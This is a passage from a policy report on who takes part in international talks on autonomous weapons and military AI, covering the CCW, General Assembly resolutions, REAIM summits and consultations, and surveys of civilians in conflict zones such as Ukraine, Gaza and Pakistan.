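The equal right to object does little for a government that cannot send anyone to the talks. Article 36, a British organisation that works to reduce harm from weapons, studied attendance at disarmament meetings in 2015 and 2016. It found that poorer countries were less likely than richer ones to attend, and less likely to speak when they did.

The organisation also found that women made up about a quarter of the delegates at a typical meeting and gave fewer than a fifth of the statements, and that almost half of the delegations had no women. In *Still Behind the Curve* (2019), the UN Institute for Disarmament Research found that women were 32 percent of participants in meetings of more than 100 people and 20 percent in smaller ones. If the detailed drafting happens in small meetings, the 32 percent figure overstates women's influence on the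 text. These studies are several years old and cover disarmament in general, so they can't show who was present in November 2026.

Newer evidence comes from the written version of Brazil's statement on autonomous weapons, in which Varella lists 44 endorsing states, two more than the number given in the statement itself. Twenty are European and five are African. Only two, Mozambique and Sierra Leone, are low-income countries by the World Bank's categories for 2025. Yet a group of African states joined the same call six months later, which suggests that their earlier absence did not mean opposition. They may not have had enough staff following the talks to sign in time, or may have preferred to act as a group.

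The timetable also favors large delegations. Schialer consulted missions in Geneva, so the consultations were harder to follow for a government with no diplomats there, or with only one who also covered trade, health and human rights. On the last night of the conference, a delegation of one or two people had to watch the wording on the screen, talk to allies in the corridor and consult a ministry at home until half past four in the morning. As the original deadline approached on Friday evening, Reuters saw Russian and American delegates huddled around the Swiss president.

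To reduce the gap, the parties set up a sponsorship programme in 2006 that uses voluntary contributions to pay for delegates from developing countries to travel to Geneva and stay there. The programme helps more states attend, but it depends on what donors give each year, and travel funding does not provide a ministry with a lawyer who can analyse a new draft overnight. Funding shortages can also affect every delegation at once. In 2017 the UN cancelled what would have been the expert group's first session because states had not paid their dues.

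Observers have similar problems. An organisation needs accreditation and enough money to keep someone in Geneva, one of the world's most expensive cities, and a speaker from Sudan or Yemen also needs a Swiss visa. Survivors of mines and cluster bombs were prominent in the talks that banned those weapons, but the CCW reserves no place for people who have lived under the threat of drone strikes.

### New York, Belén and Freetown

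The General Assembly gives every UN member one vote and can pass a resolution by majority. In December 2024 it adopted one on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, so the American and Israeli votes in October 2026 were a change.

The 2024 resolution led to open consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025. Nearly 100 countries attended, along with the ICRC, campaigners and researchers. States outside the CCW took part on the same terms as the parties. The agenda was also wider than in Geneva, where delegates mostly discuss how the law of war applies to a weapon. In New York they also discussed human rights, ethics and the risk that armed groups will acquire the technology. Police use of such weapons was also more likely to come up there.

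However, the New York meeting could only consult, and the decision remained with the CCW in Geneva. The resolution of October 2026 has the same weakness, since it only calls on the CCW to move to negotiations. Three weeks later, two of the five states that had voted against the resolution prevented the CCW from doing so.

Regional meetings have let smaller states take a position together. In February 2023, 33 Latin American and Caribbean states issued a communiqué in Belén, Costa Rica, calling for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty. The group included Caribbean states that have never joined the CCW. West African states made a similar call in Freetown, Sierra Leone, in April 2024. A small foreign ministry that signs such a text doesn't have to develop a position alone, and its one delegate in Geneva can cite the text when a larger state presses for a change.

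Officials negotiated both communiqués, and neither is binding. They show what governments in the two regions want but give little indication of whether those governments consulted their citizens. Their influence is easier to see in the number of states calling for negotiations than in the wording that remained after the final night of talks.

### Consensus or a treaty without the military powers

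Supporters of the consensus rule argue that rules on autonomous weapons will do little unless the states that build them accept them. A ban signed only by states such as Austria and Costa Rica would not stop Russia from using autonomous drones. The CCW's one clear success supports this view. In 1995 its parties banned weapons designed to blind people with lasers before armies had deployed them widely, and China, Russia and the United States all eventually joined that protocol. But few generals thought they needed blinding lasers, whereas AI-assisted weapons are already in use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, and the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the conference.

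Consensus also gives the smallest party the same veto as the largest, which is an argument for it on grounds of equality, but some states can use that veto much more easily than others. Russia held up a conference for days despite objections from most of the delegations present. A low-income government that depends on other delegations for aid or trade would find that much harder, so in practice the rule mainly protects states that can withstand being unpopular.

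The November outcome weakens the case further. To keep Russia and the United States in the process, the majority gave up almost everything it had proposed, but neither country promised to accept binding rules in 2028. Both do remain in the process, which may be useful if either government changes its mind.

The main alternative is for willing states to write a treaty elsewhere. States did this in 1997 for anti-personnel mines and in 2008 for cluster munitions, after talks in the CCW had produced too little. Before the November conference opened, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a "parallel process" on the same model. No single state could block such a treaty, and its organisers could decide how much time to give observers.

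More than 160 states joined the mine treaty and destroyed tens of millions of stored mines. The United States never joined, but it has used almost no mines since 1991. Russia also stayed out and has laid mines across much of Ukraine. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland decided to leave the treaty, citing the threat from Russia. The states with most reason to fear a neighbour outside a ban may therefore be the first to abandon it, and some of them might never join a ban on autonomous weapons.

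A treaty without the major powers could still limit the spread of autonomous weapons. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute points out that some of these weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, are easy to buy or build. Most of the world's armies will import theirs. If 100 states agreed not to buy, sell or host certain systems, the market for those systems would shrink. A company that sells to both Europe and the United States might then find it cheaper to build one version that met the rules.

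States can also avoid the veto within the UN by taking a treaty to the General Assembly. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty to regulate the arms trade. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week by 154 votes to 3. Russia abstained and has never joined, and the United States signed but did not ratify. China also abstained but joined in 2020, so a state that does not support a treaty at first may still join later.

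The General Assembly is the better forum for participation. It would admit Iran, Myanmar, Sudan and the other states that the CCW leaves out, and the military powers could argue their case but not end the discussion. The General Assembly would not make those powers obey the result, but the CCW has not done so either. States could also continue the CCW talks in Geneva until 2028 while preparing a text for the General Assembly, and the prospect of a vote there might give Russia and the United States a reason to bargain that they did not have in November.

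Changing the forum would help governments more than civilians. If Sudan had a full vote on every clause, its army-led government would cast it, and that government is a party to the war in which drones are killing Sudanese civilians.

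## Summits and regional consultations on wider military uses of AI

The CCW talks do not cover software that sorts intelligence or recommends targets, so governments discuss it mainly at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, held outside the United Nations since 2023, and in a newer series of UN exchanges. Neither forum has a mandate to write binding rules.

The separation is partly due to timing. According to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a web page from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), the General Assembly first considered the subject in 2024, after groups of states had discussed it outside the UN. By 2024, the talks on autonomous weapons had been running for about a decade.

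Decision-support systems are also harder for states to define and ban than autonomous weapons, because they combine data feeds, models and screens, some of which also do harmless work. Human Rights Watch argues that anyone who treats AI as a single "weapon" misunderstands it. The group wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and, for other systems, a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until states have agreed on safeguards.

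Some governments want to keep the two subjects separate to avoid confusing them. But that leaves only the weaker forums to deal with software such as Lavender, whose recommendations officers reportedly approved within seconds.

### Five meetings before the summit

Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened five regional consultations in 2025 to prepare for the third REAIM summit. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran the sessions, and its 2026 report, *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* by Afina, gives the fullest account of them.

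| Region | Place and date in 2025 | Host or co-host |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | Seoul, 20–21 May | South Korea |
| Europe and North America | Geneva and online, 5 June | France |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Islamabad, 17–18 June | Pakistan |
| Africa | Nairobi, 27–28 August | Kenya |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | New York and online, 8–9 December | Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands |

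South Korea and Spain paid for UNIDIR's study, and the UNIDIR programme that carried it out also receives support from seven European governments and Microsoft. Afina nevertheless records plenty of criticism of REAIM, which makes the account more credible. But Afina rarely names the states behind a view, so readers can't tell how many are meant by "a number of states".

The hosts decided which governments to invite, and each government decided whom to send. Companies, academics and campaigners had a narrower role. A few spoke on an opening panel, and others could join a tabletop exercise. In every city except Geneva, UNIDIR then held a separate one-day round table for these groups, which state delegates could also attend. In Geneva, the groups took part in designated segments of the one-day meeting.

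The regional consultations had similar agendas. States described their national policies and the opportunities and risks they saw in military AI. They then explained why they had or had not endorsed the texts of the first two summits, and what they wanted from the third.

The agenda focused on how to use AI responsibly, which left little room for governments that wanted armies to use less of it. Several Latin American and Caribbean states objected to counting greater lethality as an "opportunity" because they thought this contradicted the idea of responsibility. By contrast, some states argued that the nature of modern warfare made it responsible to acquire military AI. The Latin American meeting also covered policing, border security and organised crime, because the region's armed forces often handle these. This made it the only one of the five meetings whose formal scope included security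 AI.

In the tabletop exercise, participants imagined buying three kinds of AI system and voted on which of ten safeguards mattered most. For decision-support systems, review by an independent third party received 16 percent of the votes at the European and North American meeting, 11 percent at the Latin American one, 4 percent in Islamabad, 2 percent in Nairobi and 1 percent in Seoul. Afina cautions that a low share does not mean participants thought a safeguard unimportant. Some of the vote counts are also very small. The Latin American percentages are consistent with a total of 27 votes, in which case three people or groups could have produced the 11 percent. None of the ten safeguards would have let people complain about a system used where they lived.

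### Who was missing from the consultations

In the Asia-Pacific, participants noted that the Pacific islands remained underrepresented. Many also said that universities and regional bodies lacked money for this work and had to rely partly on philanthropy.

Governments in Latin America and the Caribbean differed in how much they consulted outside experts in their own countries, and some dealt mainly with defence colleges. Staff at these colleges know the military well but usually answer to the same ministry as the armed forces. A government that consults only them is unlikely to hear from people who have experienced military or police surveillance.

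Participants in Islamabad wanted others to recognise states as the primary stakeholders in their region, partly because government agencies there do much of the research on military AI. They also cited distrust between governments and other groups, and the growing power of large technology companies. These are reasonable grounds for caution about companies, but giving states this status would also require an independent human rights group to get a government's permission to take part.

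The African consultation came closest to addressing who would be harmed. Participants called on governments to identify vulnerable communities in conflict and suggested starting from the harms people suffer, since high-level international norms may clash with local values. However, the format included no session in which such communities spoke for themselves.

A few states asked how the hosts chose whom to invite to the consultations and the summits. In 2023, the Dutch government did not invite Russia, a major military power, to the first summit. Trouble getting visas and the meetings' reliance on English also made it harder for delegates to take part, as did late access to the 2024 summit text, which a few states saw only when they arrived. Many felt that defence officials had been left out too, and a few states thought some topics were too sensitive for anyone else to discuss.

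Participants also proposed that governments promote their own experts and pass their names to the organisers. This might help a little-known researcher in Lima attend a summit, but few governments would nominate their harshest critics.

### From the consultations to A Coruña

Spain hosted the third summit in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, eight weeks after the last consultation of the 2025 round. South Korea had drawn on an earlier round of consultations when it wrote the second summit's outcome text. The third summit's text, *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), does not mention the 2025 round.

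The text includes some of what participants wanted. They had asked for practical measures and more specific language on decision support, and the text recommends training before operational use, incident reporting and a named official in each government. It also states that decision-support systems should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". Participants had also asked whether pressing a button could count as meaningful human involvement, which the text does not resolve.

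These ideas may also have come from the Global Commission (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry set up. The commission published its advice in *Responsible by Design* (2025). RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research institute, finds two of the commission's five core recommendations in the summit text. The drafters left out the other three: a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

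They left out nuclear weapons. RSIS attributes the missing commitment to nuclear-armed states, which want no conditions on their arsenals. Some Latin American states objected to the nuclear language in the 2024 text for a different reason, fearing it would make the weapons seem legitimate. Other states at the consultations had wanted REAIM to do more about nuclear weapons.

African states had been particularly worried about AI reaching armed groups. The final text mentions such groups only in a paragraph on protecting data from manipulation. It mentions civilians once, as people whom military AI may help to protect, and does not mention vulnerable communities. The last part is headed "Recommendations for engagement with industry, academia and civil society", but all four of its paragraphs concern industry and none mentions civil society.

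### Fewer endorsements, and no superpower

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 on the day, 45 on a later list | No | No |

Representatives of 85 states attended in A Coruña, and well under half of those states signed on the day. The later list of 45 signatories, in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), includes all six governments that convened or hosted the consultations. Twenty-eight of the signatories are European, not counting Armenia, Georgia and Turkey. Four are African and three are Latin American. No Pacific island states are on the list, nor are Russia, India or Israel.

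Attendees gave several reasons for the lower number of signatories, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. One was that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries reluctant to sign joint agreements. Afina, who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even though the text is not binding. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want sensible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

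A missing signature does not always mean opposition. At the consultations, some states said they could not endorse a text before finishing their own national policy, or had nobody with clear authority to approve it. Many that had refused to endorse the Seoul text kept attending. These reasons for not endorsing may apply to states with small foreign ministries, but they hardly apply to the United States or China.

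### An open call for views at the United Nations

The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat without needing an invitation, has also taken up the subject. In December 2024 it adopted resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI, with a focus on uses other than autonomous weapons.

UN officials wrote to every state on 12 February 2025. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) reproduces the 50 replies received by 11 April. The table sorts the states by UN regional group and counts the United States, formally an observer in the Western group, as a member.

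| Who replied | Replies |
|---|---|
| Western European and other states | 13 of 29 |
| Asia-Pacific states | 8 of 54 |
| Latin American and Caribbean states | 5 of 33 |
| Eastern European states | 4 of 23 |
| African states | 1 of 54 (Egypt) |
| European Union | 1 |
| Other regional bodies | 1 (African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights) |
| ICRC | 1 |
| Civil society | 12 |
| Scientific community | 3 |
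| Industry | 1 (Microsoft) |

China, Russia, India, Iran, Israel and Ukraine replied, but the United States did not. The UN posted later replies on its website, so the table shows who replied in time to inform the report.

The 12 civil society replies represent fewer than 12 separate voices. One came from the Global Commission, which the Dutch foreign ministry created. Three came from Stop Killer Robots: one from the main campaign, one from its youth network and a joint reply from its New Zealand branch.

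The resolution also had UN officials summarise states' views in the body of the report but only reproduce everyone else's in an annex. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, for example, wanted to prohibit all military use of AI. Writing for the group, Acheson (2025) said in *WILPF Inputs to the UN Secretary-General’s Report on Artificial Intelligence* that countries of the Global South were already becoming testing grounds for the technology. The first 14 of the report's 151 pages include a suggestion from states that nobody should stigmatise the technology, but not the group's argument.

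### Three days in Geneva

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a second resolution, 80/58, which set up a meeting in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The resolution, as quoted in the invitation from the UN's disarmament chief, Nakamitsu (2026), opened the meeting to the "full participation" of states, regional organisations, the ICRC, academics, civil society and industry. Anyone without a UN pass had to register.

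The agenda in UNODA's *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) divided the meeting into 13 sessions. One hour was for states to present their initiatives, and another was for everyone else to present theirs, including companies, which were invited to demonstrate products. Campaigners also spoke outside that hour. Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) was for the session on proposed rules, and Stop Killer Robots prepared a statement for the session on next steps.

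The United States was among the countries that stayed away from the UN meeting, according to *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026). Russia attended and firmly opposed any binding measures. Participants considered options ranging from a legal ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus on these but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. India also took part, and NDTV reports that its ambassador, Charanjeet Singh, called for fair access to AI for developing countries. The meeting therefore included two military powers, Russia and India, that are not on Spain's list of endorsers of REAIM's latest text.

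Campaigners had much more freedom to speak in June than observers would have at the autonomous weapons conference in November. States gave up little by letting them speak, because the June meeting had no treaty text to negotiate and its formal outcome was a factual summary that UN officials would write for the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months considering what the General Assembly might do next. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), an analysis from the Geneva policy centre GCSP, described a chance to combine the scattered discussions in one permanent UN forum, but warned that this would be difficult because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together.

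### Whether informal forums widen participation

REAIM's supporters have a good case when it comes to consulting governments. No state can veto a summit, and officials can explore a subject before their country has a policy on it. Regional meetings also seem to reach governments that do not reply in writing. Only one African state replied within the two months allowed by the UN's call. The percentages from one round of the tabletop exercise fit a total of 135 votes in Nairobi, 95 in Seoul and 30 in Geneva. If participants had similar numbers of votes in all three cities, Nairobi had the largest turnout. Companies and campaigners could vote too, so the figures do not show how many governments attended.

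Participants also gave the 2024 consultations some credit for the many African strategies covering military AI that took shape in 2024 and 2025. The claim is plausible, but participants were speaking to the organisers, and the governments might have written strategies anyway as the technology spread.

The complaint about invited states is also well founded. Many governments at the consultations preferred to keep formal talks between states inside the UN, where they know the rules of procedure. Small ministries can't follow several forums, and some worried that talks they had missed would still influence what others expected of them. Some participants saw REAIM as Western-led. An open invitation did not remove that imbalance. The Western group has 15 percent of the UN's members but made up 42 percent of the states that replied to the Secretary-General and 49 percent of those that endorsed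 the A Coruña text.

Critics may underestimate the case for giving industry a prominent role. Most of the governments consulted expect to buy military AI from abroad, and they need to ask sellers what data they used and who will be liable for a malfunction. Afina adds that large technology companies often engage with questions of responsible use, while specialised defence firms may not, so the companies that take part may not be the ones whose products worry people most. But buyers and sellers can agree on terms that suit them both without hearing from anyone who lives where the buyer will use the product.

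Campaigners face the same travel costs here as in the autonomous weapons talks, though online meetings are cheaper. UNODA's *Key Takeaways of The Military AI, Peace & Security Dialogues 2025* reports that two public webinars drew 205 and 187 people, of whom half represented governments and about 30 percent came from civil society.

Informal forums have therefore widened participation mainly among officials, companies and professional experts. Without a treaty or a vote, a future REAIM host could publish its invitation list and the reasons for it, pay for travel and interpretation, and say which requests from the consultations it left out of the summit text. The host's freedom to choose guests, which critics object to, would also let it act on the African proposal and invite people from the communities the proposal identified.

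## People living in conflict zones

Few surveys of people in countries at war have covered the use of robots and drones in combat. The main exception is the ICRC's *Millennials on War* (2019), for which Ipsos questioned 16,288 people aged 20 to 35 in 16 countries, seven of them in conflict. Ipsos asked what would happen to civilian casualties "if robots and drones replace human combatants in the future".

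| Place | How Ipsos reached people | Fewer civilian casualties | More | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | Online | 49% | 32% | 13% |
| Israel | Online | 38% | 33% | 22% |
| Nigeria | In person | 38% | 30% | 25% |
| Afghanistan | In person | 37% | 44% | 16% |
| Ukraine | Telephone | 32% | 44% | 20% |
| Syria | Telephone | 30% | 37% | 30% |
| Palestine | In person | 14% | 45% | 33% |

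On average, living in a country at war made little difference to whether respondents expected fewer or more casualties. When each country is counted equally, 34 percent of respondents in the seven conflict countries expected fewer and 38 percent expected more. In the nine countries that the survey classed as peaceful, which included Russia, the figures were 30 and 34 percent.

The conflict countries differed far more from one another. Palestinians were the least likely of all 16 groups to expect fewer casualties, and Colombians tied with Mexicans as the most likely. Israelis were almost three times as likely as Palestinians to think that robots and drones would spare civilians. Young Swiss adults, who had no experience of war, were exactly as likely as Palestinians to expect more deaths.

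The question asked for a forecast, so someone who expected more casualties might still have wanted their own army to have the machines. It also did not mention AI, so many respondents may have pictured a remotely piloted drone. Ipsos nevertheless described the results as views on artificial intelligence, and an ICRC summary described the machines as "not controlled by humans".

For the ICRC's *People on War* (2016), the polling network WIN/Gallup surveyed 17,762 people in 16 countries, ten of them affected by war. AI was not among the survey's nine topics, but one question was about more accurate weapons, which supporters of military AI often promise. In both the war-affected countries and the comparison countries, 71 percent thought greater accuracy was important for reducing the number of victims. But 81 percent in the war-affected countries thought more effective laws were important, compared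 with 71 percent in the other countries. In Yemen, 84 percent thought greater accuracy was important and 95 percent thought reducing the number of weapons was. In Israel, the figures were 79 and 34 percent.

Neither survey covered Iran, Pakistan or Sudan, and the answers may no longer reflect current opinion. In 2019, 25 percent of young Ukrainians supported their country developing nuclear weapons. By December 2024, 73 percent of Ukrainians supported restoring a nuclear arsenal, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two-thirds of Ukrainians support restoring country's nuclear arsenal* (2024). The two polls differed in age group and wording, and support in the later one fell when the pollster attached conditions, but the full-scale invasion probably explains much of the 48-point gap.

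### Support in Ukraine, objections in Gaza

The case for autonomous weapons in Ukraine comes mostly from officials and the arms industry. The head of the defence ministry's new AI centre told AP (2026) that AI is "about our survival". Russian jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot, so developers want drones that can stay on a target without that link. Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes an effort to take soldiers out of direct combat while keeping human oversight of strikes.

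It is plausible that most Ukrainians agree, but pollsters do not seem to have asked them about military AI since 2019, only about everyday AI. ZN.UA's *The attitude of Ukrainians towards artificial intelligence is surprisingly light-hearted* reports a 2023 survey in which a third of adults did not know what AI was. Among those who did, 34 percent wanted the state to restrict chatbots and 32 percent opposed any controls. Kravchenko's *Survey* reports another poll, in which about 90 percent had heard of AI and 63 percent did not really use it.

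In GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, former government adviser Kateryna Bondar described an incident in which software classified a Ukrainian soldier as a Russian one. Nobody died, but the mistake persuaded those involved to keep the final decision with a human. Bondar said they did this more for safety than for ethical reasons.

In Gaza, people encounter such systems as targets. In CIVICUS's 2025 interview *The Lesson from Gaza Is Clear*, Dima Samaro, a Palestinian lawyer who runs a digital rights group, said that people fleeing south had to submit to facial recognition at military checkpoints and that constant scanning left them feeling hunted. Samaro called for bans on arms exports and an end to military exemptions in AI laws. This is one advocate's account and does not show how many Gazans share these demands, but a representative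 sample is especially hard to get in a war zone.

Ukrainian officials and Palestinian campaigners disagree less than they seem to, because the officials are talking about weapons their own army would control, while Samaro is talking about systems a foreign army uses on Palestinians. A Ukrainian who wants autonomous drones to defend Kharkiv would presumably object to Russian software choosing targets there. A useful survey would ask people about both uses and whether they would accept a rule that applied to both armies.

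Russian soldiers are also attacked with drones. CSIS quotes one who had surrendered: "On the battlefield I did not see a single Ukrainian soldier. Only drones." Prisoners cannot speak freely, so their testimony needs to be read with care, but soldiers have a particular interest in whether a machine can recognise a surrender.

### Rival polls from Pakistan's tribal areas

American drone strikes in north-west Pakistan led to an earlier argument over what people living under drones think. Polls of residents are not evidence about autonomous weapons, because pilots flew these aircraft remotely. But residents, like people living under AI-assisted targeting, could not see how targets were chosen.

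In 2009 the Aryana Institute, a Pakistani research group, handed out 650 questionnaires in places that drones often hit, and 550 people replied. Fifty-two percent considered the strikes accurate, and 55 percent said the strikes did not spread fear among ordinary people. A year later the New America Foundation and Terror Free Tomorrow, two American organisations, commissioned interviews with 1,000 people across all seven tribal districts. Seventy-six percent opposed the strikes, and only 16 percent thought they accurately hit militants.

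Some of the difference may be real, since people in districts the Taliban had taken over might have welcomed attacks on the group. Fear may explain some of it too, because militants killed people they suspected of helping the Americans. The second poll had the better sample, but it included many people who lived far from any strike.

In 2012, law clinics at Stanford and New York University interviewed 69 survivors of drone strikes, witnesses and relatives. Many described anxiety whenever they heard a drone, and some had stopped going to gatherings. The researchers could not enter the area safely and worked with legal charities that opposed the strikes, so their interviewees were not a representative sample. The interviews are better evidence of what the harm was like than of how many people thought the strikes were worth it.

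### What gets in the way of asking

Displaced people leave behind the addresses and telephone numbers that pollsters rely on. In 2016 the ICRC's pollster could not work inside Syria, so it questioned 800 Syrians in Lebanon, starting with a few contacts who led it to others. In 2019 Ipsos telephoned people inside Syria but left out Idlib because of the fighting. The survey covered areas with 93 percent of the population but missed many of the people under bombardment. Ipsos had also planned to include South Sudan, but switched to South Africa, a country at peace, after running into obstacles during the pilot.

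Fear of reprisal is hard to detect in the results. Ipsos asked the Syrian authorities to approve its questionnaire, which helped protect interviewers but gave respondents little reason to feel safe. Hardly any Syrians declined to answer the question about robots. They may have felt free to speak, or they may have chosen whatever answer seemed safest. Fighting also limited who could be interviewed. In some insecure Afghan districts, interviewers could go house to house to meet men but not women, so Ipsos replaced the women it had planned to interview with men.

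Occupation can put a whole population out of pollsters' reach. Ukrainian telephone companies could not operate in Crimea in 2019, so the survey excluded it. An April 2026 poll of 1,005 people, described in UNN's *57% of Ukrainians oppose withdrawing the AFU from the Donetsk region* (2026), covered only government-controlled territory, which left out Ukrainians living under Russian occupation and surveillance. The problem extends well beyond Ukraine. The ICRC's *Humanitarian Outlook 2026* estimates that more than 204 million people live in areas that armed groups control or contest.

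Censorship can come from the state or from respondents themselves. In a poll reported in the Kyiv Independent's *Around 90% of Ukrainians believe government should be criticized even during war*, 58 percent said criticism of the government during war should be balanced so as not to destabilise the country. Some of them might keep doubts about a new weapon to themselves. Researchers can sometimes work around censorship by asking about an invented case. *Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones* (Zernova and Rodionova, 2025) used short scenarios to study whom Russians hold responsible for what military drones do, which is probably a safer subject in Russia than whether the army should use them.

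Language also excludes people, though less obviously. Ipsos translated its 2019 questionnaire into Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba for Nigeria, but not into Kanuri, which many people speak in the region where the Boko Haram insurgency began. For Ukraine, Ipsos lists only a Russian version. Technical terms are another barrier. If a third of adults don't know what AI is, most answers to a question about "decision-support systems" will be guesses unless the interviewer explains the term.

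Consent in a war requires more than agreement to an interview. Ipsos followed the usual practice of telling people that taking part was voluntary and that they could withdraw. But someone who depends on aid may not feel able to refuse an organisation that provides it. Nobody can foresee who will later hold the records. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the New York Post reported that they were using American biometric data to hunt people down. A survey about targeting software should therefore collect as little identifying information as possible.

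### Polling close to the front

Surveys in Ukraine show that careful polling is possible during a major war. For its report *Red Lines for Ukraine* (2025), the Razumkov Centre interviewed people face to face in most of the country. In five front-line regions, it did so only in places that the government controlled and that were free of fighting. The centre also carried out a national survey on security for *За лінією фронту* ("Beyond the Front Line", 2025), which the Folke Bernadotte Academy, a Swedish government agency, wrote for Ukrainian officials, police and other security bodies. A channel therefore already exists for passing such answers to people who could use them.

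Living near the front changes some survey answers a great deal. Bukvy's *Ukrainians show their stamina for war* reports a poll by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology in which 63 percent of Ukrainians were willing to endure the war for as long as necessary. In the front-line regions of Kharkiv and Donetsk, the figure was 38 percent, down from over 70 percent in February 2024.

The same institute found almost no regional difference in support for giving up territory. Support ranged from 30 percent in central Ukraine to 36 percent in the south, according to Bukvy's *New poll reveals 32% of Ukrainians "open to territorial concessions for peace"*. With perhaps 100 front-line residents in a national sample of 1,000, chance could easily produce a gap of six points but not one of 25.

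Opinion on autonomous weapons could follow either pattern. People near the front would benefit most from a drone that stops an attack, but they are also most at risk from one that mistakes a resident for a soldier. Pollsters would need to interview several hundred people there to find out what they think. Adding a few questions to an existing survey would be cheap, but it would still miss people in the most dangerous towns.

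### People with disabilities

Even a good wartime survey sample can miss people with disabilities. *The risks of autonomous weapons* (2022), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, argues that people with disabilities, including those injured in conflict, had been left out of the debate on these weapons from the start. The article was self-funded with a contribution from Stop Killer Robots, so it was not neutral, but the gap it identifies is real. In its 2019 survey, Ipsos set quotas for age, sex, region and type of settlement, but not for disability. It also relied on ordinary telephone calls in Syria and Ukraine, which many deaf people cannot use.

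The article traces the danger to several causes that reinforce one another. A model trained on few images of disabled people may misread how they look or move. Soldiers and police may have the same biases and fail to correct the mistake. Someone who cannot hear a warning or run is less likely to escape, and may later find it harder to reach a hospital or a court.

Much of the evidence about the technology comes from civilian life. The writers heard from people who could not open bank accounts because they were unable to give fingerprints or other biometric data. Humans also make fatal mistakes. The article cites the killing of an autistic Palestinian, over which an Israeli officer faced possible charges. A fair test would therefore compare the software's errors with those of the people it assists or replaces, and report the results for disabled people separately.

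There is also a legal argument for consulting disabled people. The UN disability convention requires its parties, which include most states, to "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people in decisions that concern them, and it covers their safety in armed conflict. A government that negotiates on autonomous weapons without consulting its disabled citizens is arguably neglecting a duty it has already accepted.

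### People under surveillance at checkpoints and borders

Security AI affects people long before anyone fires a shot. Amnesty International's 2023 report *Automated Apartheid* uses testimony from residents and soldiers to describe Red Wolf, a facial recognition system at Israeli checkpoints in Hebron. The system adds new faces to its database without people's consent, and soldiers can turn people away if it does not recognise them, even when they are on their way home. Residents who object cannot vote in the state that runs the system. An official consultation would also be hard to trust if people had to pass a scanner to attend.

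Migrants are in a similar position. Samaro says that Frontex, the EU's border agency, now patrols the Mediterranean with Israeli drones of a kind used earlier in Gaza. The people on the boats are not EU citizens, have no fixed address, and often have good reason to avoid officials. Researchers can still reach them after they arrive. For *Technological Testing Grounds* (2020), the lawyer Petra Molnar drew on more than 40 conversations with refugees and other people on the move. One man in Brussels said that border guards hated Black people like him, and added, "Their computers hate us too." Conversations like these can reveal a harm that officials would not think to ask about in a questionnaire, though they cannot show how common it is.

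### What survivors changed in earlier treaties

Survivors of other weapons had no automatic right to speak in treaty talks either. They gained a place because they organised and because governments were willing to let them in.

In the 1990s, people who had lost limbs to landmines joined the International Campaign to Ban Landmines and met diplomats in person. One of them, Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs, helped accept the campaign's Nobel Peace Prize in 1997. When states negotiated the mine treaty in Oslo that year, the campaign was an official observer. Survivors and their allies pressed for help for the injured as well as a ban. The treaty requires states "in a position to do so" to assist with victims' care, rehabilitation and return to social and economic life. Its preamble cites the campaign as evidence of the public conscience, the idea behind the Martens clause.

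The 2008 cluster munitions treaty went further. Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who had lost his arms and legs, became a spokesman for the campaign, and a group of survivors called the Ban Advocates lobbied delegates throughout the talks. The treaty counts families and communities as victims as well as the people injured. It requires each party to assist victims in areas it controls and to consult them. The consultation requirement is worded almost the same as the one in the disability convention, which states had adopted two years earlier.

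At the 2017 negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons, states heard from survivors of Hiroshima and from Sue Coleman-Haseldine, an Aboriginal woman who grew up near British test sites in Australia. The treaty recognises the suffering of people harmed by nuclear attacks and tests, and the disproportionate harm to indigenous peoples. It also requires parties to help victims and take steps to clean up contaminated land.

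The ICRC, campaigners and sympathetic governments also wanted these provisions, so survivors were only part of the cause. But the texts changed on medical care, livelihoods and who counts as a victim, the subjects survivors had most to say about. Survivors had less influence on the states with the weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined the 2017 treaty.

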